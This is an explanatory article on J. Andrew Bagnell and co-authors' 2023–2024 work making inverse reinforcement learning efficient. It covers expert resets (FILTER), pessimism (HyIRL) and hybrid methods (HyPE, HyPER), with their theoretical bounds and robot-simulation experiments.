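# J. Andrew Bagnell's work on efficient inverse reinforcement learning

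## Why inverse reinforcement learning was expensive before 2023

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) teaches a machine a task from examples of someone doing it well. It uses the examples to infer a reward function, a numerical score for behavior, and trains the machine to get a high score rather than copy the examples move by move. The method suits tasks such as driving, where a person can show good behavior more easily than write it down as code. Its main drawback has been the amount of computation it requires, because the machine has to learn the task again by trial and error every time the reward function changes.

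J. Andrew Bagnell is a roboticist who has worked on learning from demonstrations since the 2000s. Bagnell was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) from 2004 to 2018, and the CMU Robotics Institute's website lists Bagnell as a Consulting Professor. Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, lists Bagnell as a co-founder and its Chief Scientist. In 2023 and 2024, Bagnell, Gokul Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury, Zhiwei Steven Wu and others published three papers that made inverse reinforcement learning more efficient, partly by returning to ideas that Bagnell had helped develop twenty years earlier.

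Reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation learning problems both have states (such as a car's position and speed), actions (such as steering or braking) and a horizon H, the number of time steps in an episode. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. A reward function assigns a number, here between −1 and 1, to each pair of state and action, and the value of a policy is its average total reward per episode. In ordinary RL, a designer writes the reward function and the computer searches for a policy of high value. In imitation learning, the reward is unknown, and the learner has only demonstrations, which are recordings of the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took there.

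Behavioral cloning, the least demanding way to use demonstrations, is supervised learning of the expert's actions at the expert's states, with no interaction with the environment. Its errors can compound. A cloned driver that drifts a little reaches states that no demonstration covers, and makes more mistakes there. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small problem named Cliff, in which one wrong action drops the learner into a state it can never leave. Suppose an episode lasts H = 100 steps, and the learner errs only on the first step, with probability 0.1. Its error rate on the expert's states averages just 0.001 per step. But in one episode out of ten it falls immediately and incurs a loss of 1 on each of the 100 steps, so its average loss per episode is about 10. In general, an average error of ε per step can lead to a total loss on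 the order of εH².

IRL lets the learner act during training and compares the states it reaches with the states the expert reaches, so time spent at the bottom of the cliff counts in the comparison. The 2021 paper proves that if training leaves a gap of ε per step in this comparison, the loss over H steps grows only as εH, which is the reason to use IRL despite the computation it requires.

### The game between policy and reward

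Swamy and colleagues treat IRL as a game. The policy player picks a policy for the learner, and the reward player picks a reward function f from a fixed class of candidates. Writing J(policy, f) for the value of a policy under f, the two players solve

min over policies, max over f, of J(expert, f) − J(learner, f).

The reward player looks for the reward function f under which the expert beats the learner by the most, and the policy player tries to close that gap. If the expert's true objective is among the candidates, the gap under it is at most the largest gap over all of them. A learner that reduces the largest gap to zero therefore does as well as the expert on the true objective, even if no one knows which candidate it is. The gap can reach zero under realizability, the assumption that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, because the learner could then act exactly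 as the expert does.

Algorithms approach the solution iteratively. For example, a driving policy might hug the right-hand shoulder. The outer loop runs this policy for some episodes, compares the results with the demonstrations and chooses the f with the largest gap between the two, such as one that penalizes closeness to the shoulder. The inner loop then runs reinforcement learning with f as the reward for M steps, until the policy scores well. If the new policy keeps to the middle of the lane but brakes at every bend, the next round of the outer loop picks an f that penalizes braking. After N rounds, the procedure returns the policy with the lowest validation error.

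If each player responded only to the other's latest move, the two could cycle, with the car returning to the shoulder as soon as f stopped penalizing driving there. At least one player therefore has to account for earlier moves, which it does with a no-regret algorithm, a procedure for repeated choices whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

In the dual version of IRL, the reward player chooses f against the mixture of all policies so far, with an extra term that keeps f from changing abruptly, and the policy player trains a new best policy for the newest f. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart, Bagnell and others published in 2008, works this way. In the primal version, the policy player trains on the average of all the reward functions so far, while the reward player picks the f that best distinguishes the current policy from the expert's. Swamy, Choudhury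 and colleagues class GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a popular method from 2016, as primal in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Both versions require solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

The learned function f distinguishes the learner's behavior from the expert's, but it may not be the reward the expert is pursuing. It is most similar to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to separate generated images from real ones. Once the learner behaves exactly as the expert does, every candidate f gives a gap of zero, so the game provides no basis for choosing among them. Economists and cognitive scientists often want the reward itself, to explain why people act as they do, and the 2023 paper lists the reuse of one learned reward across several problems among the benefits of IRL. However,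 the game's guarantee covers only how well the policy performs.

### A tree with a million leaves

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues showed how much work the inner loop can require, using an example they generalized from Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis. An episode starts at the root of a tree. At each of H steps, the learner takes one of |A| actions, each leading down a different branch. The tree therefore has |A|^H leaves, each reached by exactly one sequence of actions. Every candidate reward function is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. The expert always takes the left-most branch, and the true reward is at the left-most leaf.

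In the dual version, the reward player compares the learner with the expert and puts the reward of 1 at the left-most leaf. The inner loop has to find that leaf by visiting states and observing their rewards. An episode that ends at any other leaf gives a reward of 0, which rules out only that leaf, so no search order is better than any other. The search goes through half of the leaves on average and all of them in the worst case. A policy that misses the rewarded leaf has value 0 and the expert has value 1, so even coming within half of the best achievable value takes on the order of |A|^H interactions.

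With two actions, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves at H = 20 and more than a billion at H = 30. In the primal version, the learner still has to visit every leaf to find the best one. The average of past rewards can assign reward to several leaves, and the amounts may differ because the reward player may have chosen one leaf more often than another.

This is a worst case. A reward that gave partial credit along the way would guide the search, and for some problems a fast planner can replace trial and error in the inner loop. Yet the tree is easy to imitate. One demonstration contains the whole solution, which is to go left twenty times, and behavioral cloning would learn it at once. IRL uses the demonstration only to choose f, not to guide the search. In computer science, a reduction solves one problem by turning it into another, which should normally be easier. IRL had turned imitation into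 a series of reinforcement learning problems, each potentially far harder than imitation itself.

### Knowing where a good policy goes

Ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, already had a remedy for blind search. If the learner has a list of states that a good policy passes through, it can practice in those states and skip most others, much as a few waypoints along the shortest path make a maze easier to solve.

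In 2003 Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, turned this into an algorithm. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) needs a baseline distribution for each time step, meaning a rough indication of how often a good policy is in each state at that time. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Draw states from the baseline for step H, and choose the policy for that step that earns the most immediate reward in them.
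2. Draw states from the baseline for step H − 1. Try the actions there, follow the policy from stage 1 for the remaining step, and choose the policy for step H − 1 that earns the most over both steps.
3. Continue back to the first step, leaving all the later policies as they are.

Each stage chooses only one action, because the policy for the rest of the episode is already fixed. When there are two possible actions, this is an ordinary classification problem. The algorithm estimates the return of both actions in each sampled state, labels the state with the better action and weights it by the difference between the two returns. It then trains a standard classifier, such as logistic regression, on the weighted examples.

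Suppose the baseline is the expert's own states, the nodes down the left-hand edge of the tree, and the learner can start episodes from any of them. At the lowest node, it tries both actions and finds that going left gives a reward of 1. One node higher, it tries both again and finds that going left and then following the policy it has just learned also gives a reward of 1. Twenty such stages, with two tries each, take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 steps. The number of steps now grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially.

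How much PSDP can lose depends on the baseline. Bagnell and colleagues prove that if rewards are scaled so that a policy's value is its average reward per step, between 0 and 1, and each stage comes within ε of the best available choice, PSDP falls short of any reference policy in the class by at most Hε + Hd. Here H is the number of time steps, and d measures how far the baseline is from the states that the reference policy visits. The proof replaces the reference policy's actions with PSDP's, one time step at a time. Each replacement loses at most ε on the baseline states, and the d term accounts for using those states instead of the reference policy's own. With H = 100, a d of only 0.01 allows a loss of 1, the entire range, and in the worst case the loss does depend on d in this way.

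Crude baselines nevertheless did well on the small problems in the 2003 experiments. In one maze, the robot sees only the openings around it, and no fixed rule from observations to moves gets it to the goal from every starting cell. PSDP with a uniform baseline took a total of 55 steps to reach the goal from all starting cells. Rerunning it with a baseline from its own earlier policy reduced the total to 48, while the best possible policy with unlimited memory takes 39. On a two-legged walking robot, PSDP's penalty per step was 31% lower than that of the simpler policy search that had supplied its baseline.

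PSDP returns a separate policy for every time step, which is unwieldy when an episode lasts a thousand steps. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proposed No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI), which trains one policy for all time steps. In each round, the learner repeatedly draws a random time step and a state from the baseline for that step, takes an exploratory action, then follows its current policy to the end of the episode and records the total cost. (Ross and Bagnell minimize costs where the other papers maximize rewards.) After collecting many samples, it combines them with the data from all earlier rounds and fits the policy that picks the lowest-cost actions across the combined data.

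A method that trains only on the costs of its latest policy can swing back and forth between policies. Fitting the whole history instead requires the method to perform well across many states, and with a suitably stable learner, this is enough to make the procedure no-regret. On the tree, given enough samples per round, knowledge of where the reward lies would move up at least one level each round.

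The guarantee resembles the one for PSDP. The cost of NRPI's best policy is at most that of any comparison policy in the class, plus two terms. One is H times the average regret, which goes to zero over the rounds. The other is H × Q_max × D, where Q_max is the largest possible cost remaining from any point and D is the distance between the baseline and the comparison policy's states. Because Q_max can be as large as H, Ross and Bagnell concede that the bound is meaningful only when D is very small. They add that no known method is guaranteed to move a poor baseline toward an optimal policy's states.

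In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to guess a good baseline distribution. In imitation learning, the demonstrations supply one because they are a sample of the states that a strong policy visits. Ross and Bagnell had already named the expert's state distribution as a natural choice. However, PSDP and NRPI both assume a fixed reward, whereas IRL changes the reward function f in every round, and the best policy for the reward player's latest f may go nowhere near the expert's states. Any attempt to use the two algorithms inside the game, as Swamy, Bagnell and their co-authors did in 2023, had to deal with that mismatch.

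## Restarting the learner from the expert's states (2023)

The learner only has to score as much as the expert under each f that the reward player chooses, even if another policy would score higher. Suppose the learner drives more slowly than the expert, and the reward player responds with an f that rewards speed. The best policy for that f drives as fast as the car will go, through states that appear in no demonstration, so practicing in the expert's states would prepare the learner poorly for it. But the expert's own policy scores enough, and it stays in the states that the demonstrations cover. In their 2023 paper, Swamy and colleagues therefore replaced the search for the best policy under each f with expert-competitive policy search, which need only do as well as the expert. They ran this search with expert resets, meaning that training episodes start from states taken from the demonstrations.

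The title *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* overstates the change, because the learner still searches for a policy by trial and error against a learned reward. But it starts on the expert's path, so it no longer has to search the whole state space for places where reward might be. It only has to explore locally, by trying alternatives to the expert's action and seeing how the episode turns out. In *To RL or not to RL*, Choudhury asked whether a learner that already has a distribution of good states needs to explore at all. Judging by the 2023 algorithms, it does, but only close to those states.

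### MMDP and NRMM

The paper presents two algorithms, one modeled on PSDP and the other on NRPI. Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) learns a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last step, H, to the first. At step H, it restarts the learner in states the expert reached at that step and looks for the policy with the smallest gap to the expert under whichever candidate f makes the gap largest. At step H − 1, it does the same, but counts the reward over both remaining steps and uses the policy it has just found for step H.

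MMDP swaps the inner and outer loops of conventional IRL, which picks a reward function f and then solves a whole reinforcement learning problem for it. MMDP instead picks a time step and solves the game between policy and reward at that step, where there is only one action to choose.

On the tree, MMDP starts at the lowest node of the expert's left-most branch. If the learner goes right, the reward player can put the reward at the left-most leaf and open a gap of 1. If the learner goes left, it ends up where the expert does, and no candidate f separates the two. The same holds at each higher node up to the root. The learner never explores the rest of the tree. If the reward player moves the reward to some distant leaf, the expert scores 0 too, so the learner doesn't need to find that leaf to match the expert.

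No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains one stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every time step. In each of N rounds, the reward player picks the f that best separates the current policy from the expert. The learner then runs one round of NRPI with f as the reward, restarting from the expert's states at random time steps. The primal version of the game requires that the learner not respond only to the newest f, and NRPI meets this requirement by also fitting the data from earlier rounds.

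Expert restarts also work in the dual version, where the reward player is the cautious one and the policy player responds only to the latest f. An earlier draft of the paper had denied this. It is easy to see why, since the textbook dual method asks for the best policy under each f, and restarts from the expert's states may never find it. The final version, from January 2024, includes an argument that the best policy is unnecessary. Suppose that in every round i, the learner's policy falls short of the expert by at most g under that round's reward function f_i. Then the average shortfall over the rounds is also at most g:

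(1/N) Σ [J(expert, f_i) − J(policy_i, f_i)] ≤ g.

The reward player uses a no-regret algorithm, so no single f, applied to all the rounds, would have shown a much larger average gap than the sequence it actually played. For every candidate f, therefore,

(1/N) Σ [J(expert, f) − J(policy_i, f)] ≤ g + average regret.

The regret goes to zero as N grows. If the true reward is one of the candidates, a learner that picks one of its N policies at random for each episode performs within about g of the expert. The argument never uses the best policy for f_i, but it does assume that the learner can perform as well as the expert, as it can under realizability.

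### How much cheaper the search becomes

Write |Π| for the number of candidate policies, |F| for the number of candidate reward functions and δ for the probability that the guarantee fails. Swamy and colleagues prove that one iteration of their method, solved to within an error of ε, takes

O(log(|Π||F|/δ) H³|A|²/ε²)

environment steps. The number of actions |A| is squared here, whereas in the lower bound for the tree it had H as its exponent. The numbers of policies and reward functions appear only inside a logarithm, so even a class with 2^H members adds little more than a factor of H. The resulting policy falls short of the expert by at most ε̄H², where ε̄ is the average of the errors.

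An exponential in H eventually exceeds a polynomial, but sometimes only when H is large. As an example, suppose a tree has two actions, 2^H candidate policies and 2^H candidate reward functions, one for each leaf, and δ is 0.05. To come within half of the best achievable value, as in the lower bound, ε̄H² has to be 0.5, so ε is 0.5/H². The algorithm runs for H iterations, and the calculation ignores the constants hidden by the O-notation.

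At H = 20, the logarithm is about 31, H³ is 8,000, |A|² is 4 and 1/ε² is 640,000. Multiplying these together and by 20 iterations gives a polynomial bound of roughly 10^13 steps. Exhaustive search needs about 10^6, so the bound is some ten million times larger. The two step counts are equal near H = 58. At H = 100, the polynomial bound is about 10^19 steps, while exhaustive search needs about 10^30.

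Both polynomial figures are upper bounds that must hold for every problem with the given H, |A|, |Π| and |F|, so they don't predict how many steps a real run would take, and 10^19 steps would be infeasible anyway. Most of the bound's size comes from the tiny ε needed to offset the H² in the performance gap. On the tree itself, when the reward is known, working backwards takes 420 steps at H = 20 and 10,100 at H = 100. The theorem matters because it rules out exponential growth, a guarantee no earlier IRL algorithm had. It gives no reason to expect a speedup on a short task, and only experiments can show how the algorithm performs on a particular robot.

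### Errors that restarts can hide

With a performance gap of ε̄H², MMDP and NRMM give up IRL's advantage over behavioral cloning, which was a guarantee that its loss grew with H rather than H².

The proof shows where the square comes from. It starts with an episode in which the expert acts throughout, then gives the learner the last step, then the last two, and so on until the learner acts throughout. Each handover changes the action at only one time step, in a state the expert has reached, because the expert still controls every earlier step. The learner trained in those states, so the d term that weakened PSDP's guarantee (the distance between the baseline and the states of the comparison policy) drops out. But a wrong action at one step can reduce the reward on all the steps that follow. If the loss from the handover at step t is ε_t × H, the total loss from the H handovers is ε̄H².

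Swamy and colleagues use the cliff problem to show that no better bound is possible in general. The faulty learner described earlier errs only on the first of 100 steps, with probability 0.1, and so loses 10 per episode on average. With random restarts, only one episode in 100 starts at the first step. The learner loses an average of 10 in those episodes, or 0.1 per step of the horizon, and nothing in the others. The average error ε̄ is therefore 0.001, and ε̄H² is 10, equal to the learner's loss per full episode. Ordinary IRL, which starts every episode at the beginning, would measure this loss as 0.1 per step, a hundred times larger, and would be much more likely to correct it.

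So restarts can bring back compounding errors, but Swamy and colleagues stress that they do so in far fewer circumstances than behavioral cloning. In a version of their example, the states form three rows, and the expert moves along the top one. One wrong action takes the learner to the middle row, and it returns to the top on the next step. A different wrong action takes it to the bottom row, where it stays until the end. Suppose two policies each make a mistake on the first of 100 steps with probability 0.1, one moving to the middle row and the other to the bottom. If every step off the top row loses 1 unit of reward, the first policy loses 0.1 per episode on average and the second loses 10.

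Behavioral cloning cannot tell these policies apart, because both disagree with the expert equally often in the expert's states and the demonstrations don't include what happens in the other rows. A learner that restarts from the top row, slips and plays to the end of the episode sees the outcome of both slips, so it can learn to prefer the harmless one. It still trains only its choices in the expert's states, so restarts alone do not teach it how to recover from a bad slip. On the cliff, every slip is fatal, so seeing the outcomes does not help the learner choose a less harmful one.

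### FILTER

The practical version of the method, FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets), hedges against such cases by starting each training episode from one of the expert's states with probability α, and from one of the task's ordinary starting states otherwise. At α = 0 it is standard IRL, and at α = 1 it uses only expert restarts. The restarts are meant to produce a roughly correct policy quickly, which ordinary episodes then fine-tune, including on the first step of the cliff. Swamy and colleagues note that FILTER can speed up any off-the-shelf IRL method, since the main change is where training episodes begin.

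Its guarantee is the smaller of the two it combines, min(ε̄H², ε̄_RL·H), where ε̄_RL is the average error that remains when the learner starts from the ordinary states. If training brings ε̄_RL down, errors no longer compound, but on a problem like the tree that could take an exponential number of steps. Otherwise, the learner has only the ε̄H² guarantee from the restarts.

Swamy and colleagues could prove little more than this. Guaranteeing both efficiency and linear error would require the rough policy from the restarts to always be a good starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning, needing only small improvements. That seems plausible for driving or walking, where a nearly competent policy already visits most of the relevant states, but it isn't guaranteed in general. A policy that goes wrong early can end up far from the expert's path, and the learner then faces the original search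 again in the ordinary episodes. Dice, Swamy and colleagues showed in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors* (2024) that, without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm avoids compounding errors in the worst case.

### Experiments on walking robots and mazes

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five simulated tasks. Three were locomotion tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with 25 demonstrations and random noise in the actions. The noise pushes the learner off the expert's path, where copying alone gives it little guidance. The other two were large versions of AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. They compared FILTER with standard IRL, which has no expert restarts, using 10 random seeds.

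FILTER learned faster than the baseline on four of the five problems. Swamy and colleagues describe the speedup as "remarkable" on problems where exploration is hard, such as mazes, and "moderate" on locomotion. This is roughly what one would expect from the tree example. A robot learning to walk gets feedback within a few steps on whether it is falling over, so ordinary exploration already works fairly well. In a large maze, a robot that starts at the entrance may wander for a long time without coming near the goal, but a restart can place it close to the goal.

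The best setting of α also differed. It was 0.5, an even mixture, on the locomotion tasks and 1 on the mazes, where every training episode began in one of the expert's states. Without ordinary episodes, FILTER loses the half of its guarantee that limits compounding errors. The most impressive results therefore came from a setting where only the weaker bound, ε̄H², applies. That bound describes the worst case, and these mazes were evidently not close to it.

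It is also unclear how much restarts contributed to the maze result. On AntMaze, half of each batch of training data came from the expert and half from the learner. This technique, called hybrid training, is separate from choosing where episodes start, and in 2024 experiments FILTER's success on the mazes depended on it. The locomotion tasks are clearer evidence for restarts, and the gain there was smaller.

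Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by the need to start the learner from an arbitrary state, which in practice requires a simulator. A simulator can put a car in the middle of a lane change at 100 kilometers an hour, with every other vehicle where the recording had it, but no one can do that on a road. Even in simulation, the demonstrations have to record enough to rebuild the scene. A photograph of a walking robot, for example, shows the position of its legs but not how fast they are moving. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls expert resets impractical for many real-world applications, including robotics, the field much of this work came from.

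Restarts nevertheless remained a standard tool where simulators were available, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still presents them as the way efficient imitation algorithms focus their exploration. The argument behind them doesn't require a simulator, only a policy search method that does about as well as the expert under each f. In 2024, *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* generalized the argument to algorithms that never reset the learner to the expert's states.

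## Replacing restarts with expert data in training (2024)

The methods in two papers from February 2024 add expert demonstrations to the learner's training data, so they do not need to restart the real environment in the expert's states. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by David Wu with Swamy, Bagnell, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Choudhury, argues for replacing these restarts by pointing out that a real robot cannot start an episode in midair, halfway through a backflip. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is by Juntao Ren with the same four co-authors.

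HyIRL, short for hybrid inverse reinforcement learning, is the method in the pessimism paper, but the paper titled "Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes two other methods, HyPE and HyPER.

### Low values away from the data

Most of these methods train a Q function, which estimates the total reward the learner will get if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. The learner fits this estimate to a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Adding the expert's transitions to the buffer helps by itself. David Wu and colleagues tried this with 16 demonstrations on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With the expert's data, IRL reached 90% of the expert's performance in 140 to 299 iterations. Without it, IRL was slower on all four robots, and on at least three it did not reach that level during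 the run.

On the tree, however, this may not be enough. The buffer has data showing that going left leads to reward but none about going right, so an ordinary RL algorithm may have to try all the other paths before it lowers its estimates for them.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed data set without any interaction, has a similar problem. If the Q function overrates an action that the data never show, the learner can't try the action and find out. Many offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, meaning that they give low value estimates to actions the data do not cover. In one formal version, the algorithm picks the Q function that minimizes

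E[Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] + β E[(Q(s, a) − B(s, a))²],

while the policy π maximizes the first term. The averages run over the states s and actions a in the data. The first term compares the learner's preferred action with the recorded one, and minimizing it makes the learner's choice look worse. In the second term, B(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so this term ties the estimates for recorded actions to what actually happened. The constant β sets the balance between the two.

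No demonstration on the tree goes right, so a pessimistic algorithm gives going right the lowest possible value, equal to earning −1 on every step from then on. The learner therefore goes left at every node and ignores any stray reward that f puts on a distant leaf. Behavioral cloning would do equally well on the tree, so the example shows that pessimism avoids the search but not that it improves on cloning.

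HyIRL then departs from cloning by collecting the learner's own data. In each round, an offline RL algorithm trains a policy on the buffer under the current f. The learner runs this policy in the environment and adds the new transitions to the buffer, and the reward player picks the f that best separates the expert from all the learner's policies so far. Over time the buffer accumulates the learner's mistakes and their consequences, so later policies can learn to recover from them. Pessimism then matters only for actions that neither the expert nor the learner has tried.

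David Wu and colleagues prove no bound on how many interactions HyIRL needs, so the evidence for it is experimental. They ran it with four offline algorithms (CQL, IQL, AWAC and LB-SAC) and about 64 demonstrations per task. The baseline was IRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm. It also had the expert's transitions in its buffer, so the comparison measures what pessimism adds to expert data. The table shows the average number of iterations before the policy held 90% of expert performance for five iterations in a row.

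| Inner-loop algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (baseline) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

CQL was faster than the baseline on every task, but IQL and LB-SAC were slower on HalfCheetah, where AWAC took only 12 iterations, so the results depend heavily on the offline algorithm. These are averages over three or four runs, and AWAC's 141 on Hopper has a standard error of 51, so it is indistinguishable from the baseline. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, since the offline algorithms' learning rates vary by task while SAC uses the same rate on all four.

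The clearest gain came on AntMaze-umaze, a small U-shaped version of the maze task, where HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for SAC. In a test on HalfCheetah, a random action replaced the learner's choice 1% of the time. HyIRL reached 107% of expert performance, SAC 100% and cloning 78%. The ability to recover from random actions seems to come from practicing in the environment, with or without pessimism.

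Offline algorithms that learned faster on ordinary offline tasks also tended to learn faster inside HyIRL, with a correlation of 0.61 over the 16 pairs of algorithm and task. David Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that better offline algorithms will improve IRL too. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. IQL on HalfCheetah was the slowest of the 16 pairs in both settings, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.42.

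### Matching the expert on average

Ren and colleagues are less keen on pessimism, which they say "can be brittle in practice and intractable in theory". They start instead from a general condition on policy search, the expert-relative regret oracle. A policy-search algorithm meets it if, for any sequence of reward functions f_1, …, f_N, it produces policies such that

Σ [J(expert, f_i) − J(policy_i, f_i)] ≤ Reg_π(N).

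The learner has to choose each policy before seeing that round's reward function. Reg_π(N) is the most that the learner can fall behind the expert in total over N rounds. The 2023 argument for the dual version required the learner to come close to the expert in every round. The new condition allows bad rounds as long as the total stays small. HyPER needs this weaker condition because its policy search has a guarantee only on average.

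The rest of the proof follows the 2023 argument. If r is the true reward and Reg_f(N) is the reward player's regret, measured on gaps divided by H, the random mixture of the N policies has a gap to the expert of

(1/N) Σ [J(expert, r) − J(policy_i, r)]

≤ max over f of (1/N) Σ [J(expert, f) − J(policy_i, f)]

≤ (1/N) Σ [J(expert, f_i) − J(policy_i, f_i)] + H·Reg_f(N)/N

≤ Reg_π(N)/N + H·Reg_f(N)/N.

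Only the last inequality is new, because it uses the oracle condition in place of a bound on every round. The term H·Reg_f(N)/N can shrink slowly. If Reg_f(N) is √N and H is 100, the term reaches 1 only after 10,000 rounds.

PSDP and NRPI meet the condition when they restart from the expert's states. The ICML 2024 slides for *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* list two other ways to meet it: hybrid training, which HyPE uses, and hybrid model fitting, which HyPER uses.

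### HyPE

HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation) fits its Q function to a mixture of expert and learner data. Its theory is based on HyQ, an algorithm for known rewards introduced in *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which Bagnell co-authored. In each round, HyQ runs the policy that takes the highest-valued action in every state, then refits the Q function to the offline data and all the transitions collected so far. The offline data keep a substantial share of the mixture throughout so that the learner doesn't gradually forget them as its own data accumulate.

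This can replace pessimism because the Q function needs to be accurate in only two places. If it is accurate on the expert's data, its estimate for the start of the episode can't be much below what the expert earns. If it is also accurate in the states that the learner's policy visits, the learner earns the estimated amount. The learner then does about as well as the expert, however wrong the Q function is elsewhere. If the Q function is wrong in states the learner visits, the next batch of data reveals the error.

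Song and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From A, the learner can go to B, where every action earns 1, or to C, where only one of two actions does. The offline data cover A and B but not C. A learner trained only on these data may go to C because the right action there earns 1, but pick the wrong one, earn nothing and never correct the mistake. A pessimistic learner avoids C. HyQ can go to C, observe the reward and correct its estimate.

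With M steps of HyQ in the inner loop and N rounds in the outer loop, HyPE falls short of the expert by at most

H²·O(1/√M) + H·Reg_f(N)/N.

An M on the order of H² is enough to reduce the first term to order H, so errors no longer compound. But the O-notation hides other factors. In the theorem for HyQ, the shortfall also grows with √d and with a coverage coefficient, which measures how well accuracy on the offline data carries over to the expert's policy. Here d, the bilinear rank, is roughly the number of independent ways a Q function can be wrong in the states that policies visit. The theorem also assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that updating any candidate Q function by one step gives another candidate.

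In many structured problems d is small. But on the tree, if the Q function can give every leaf its own value, d is 2^H, or about a million at H = 20, and the bound is no better than for exhaustive search. In the worst case, HyPE is therefore subject to the pessimism paper's objection that expert data in the buffer do not by themselves prevent a blind search. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that HyPE's efficiency depends on strong assumptions of this kind. FILTER's polynomial bound for expert restarts holds without such assumptions about the environment.

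HyPE also requires the expert's actions, whereas restarts can work with recordings of states alone. This requirement may be hard to avoid, since Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024) give evidence in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* that learning from state-only data is hard without the ability to restart from any state.

### HyPER

HyPER (Hybrid Policy Emulation with Resets) brings the restarts back, but inside a model of the environment that the learner has fitted itself. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Because it is only a program, it can start from any state, including the middle of a backflip. Each round has three steps:

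1. The reward player updates f.
2. The learner runs its current policy in the real environment and updates the model on a mixture of these episodes and the demonstrations.
3. The learner improves its policy inside the model, starting from the expert's states.

This amounts to running FILTER in a learned simulator. The third step comes from LAMPS, an algorithm for known costs that Vemula, Song and colleagues, including Bagnell, presented in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023). Earlier model-based methods looked for the best policy in the model, which can take exponentially many simulated steps in H and tends to produce policies that exploit the model's mistakes. LAMPS runs NRPI in the model from states that a good policy visits, which takes only polynomially many simulated steps.

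HyPER's gap to the expert is at most

(ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M)H² + H·Reg_f(N)/N,

where ε̄_π is the average error of the policy search and ε̄_M that of the model. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are among the candidate models. The square root makes the bound very sensitive to small errors in the model. At H = 100, an ε̄_M of 0.0001 contributes 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200, the largest gap possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. To contribute only 1, ε̄_M would have to be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. As with the bounds for restarts, this describes the worst case, and HyPER did far better in experiments.

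### Walking robots and the large maze

Ren and colleagues tested both methods on four MuJoCo robots (Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker), with 64 demonstrations each. As in the 2023 locomotion tests, they added random noise to the actions. HyPE and the other model-free methods ran for 1 million environment steps, and HyPER for only 150,000. HyPE and HyPER achieved the highest rewards and approached expert performance much sooner than cloning, FILTER or standard IRL, and their lead was wider on the harder tasks. The standard IRL baseline was far stronger than a popular implementation of GAIL. Ren and colleagues suspect that the advantage over FILTER comes from using the expert's actions as well as states.

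With only 5 demonstrations, HyPE still learned fastest among the model-free methods, but HyPER did rather poorly, probably because that was too little data to train an accurate model. This is a drawback for a method meant to learn from a few examples, although Ren and colleagues point out that the model could also learn from other recordings, such as a robot's undirected play.

On AntMaze-large, all the interactive baselines scored zero, including FILTER, which was run with restarts but without hybrid training. FILTER's strongest results on this task in 2023 had used both, though Ren and colleagues note that the earlier paper did not explicitly mention hybrid training. HyPE, which used hybrid training without restarts, made some progress but scored below behavioral cloning. With restarts in the real environment added, HyPE beat behavioral cloning.

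HyPER also beat cloning, without restarting the real environment. It reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts required. Inside the model, it started near the end of the expert's episodes and moved gradually toward the beginning, much as PSDP does. But the expert data set holds about a million transitions, and the model trained on 80,000 of them in advance because smaller samples left parts of the maze almost empty. The result is therefore better evidence about hard exploration than about learning from few demonstrations.

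### Choosing between the methods

Ren and colleagues advise choosing a method based on the learner's access to the environment. If a simulator can start from any state, they recommend FILTER, which has the strongest guarantees and doesn't need the expert's actions. If a model can capture the dynamics well, HyPER avoids a lot of costly or unsafe trial and error. It suits a home robot that has many tasks in the same kitchen, because the robot can use the same model for all of them. HyPE needs neither such a simulator nor a model, so it is the most widely applicable, but its efficiency depends on the hybrid algorithm inside it. The methods can also be combined, as HyPE and restarts were in the maze.

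| Method | Use of the expert data | Main requirement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER | Starting states for episodes | A simulator that can start anywhere | Polynomial interaction with full restarts |
| HyIRL | Data for pessimistic value estimates | A suitable offline RL algorithm | No interaction bound |
| HyPE | Training data for the Q function | Expert actions | Efficient if d is small and Bellman completeness holds |
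| HyPER | Training data for the model, and starting states inside it | Dynamics that a model can learn | Depends on the model's error |

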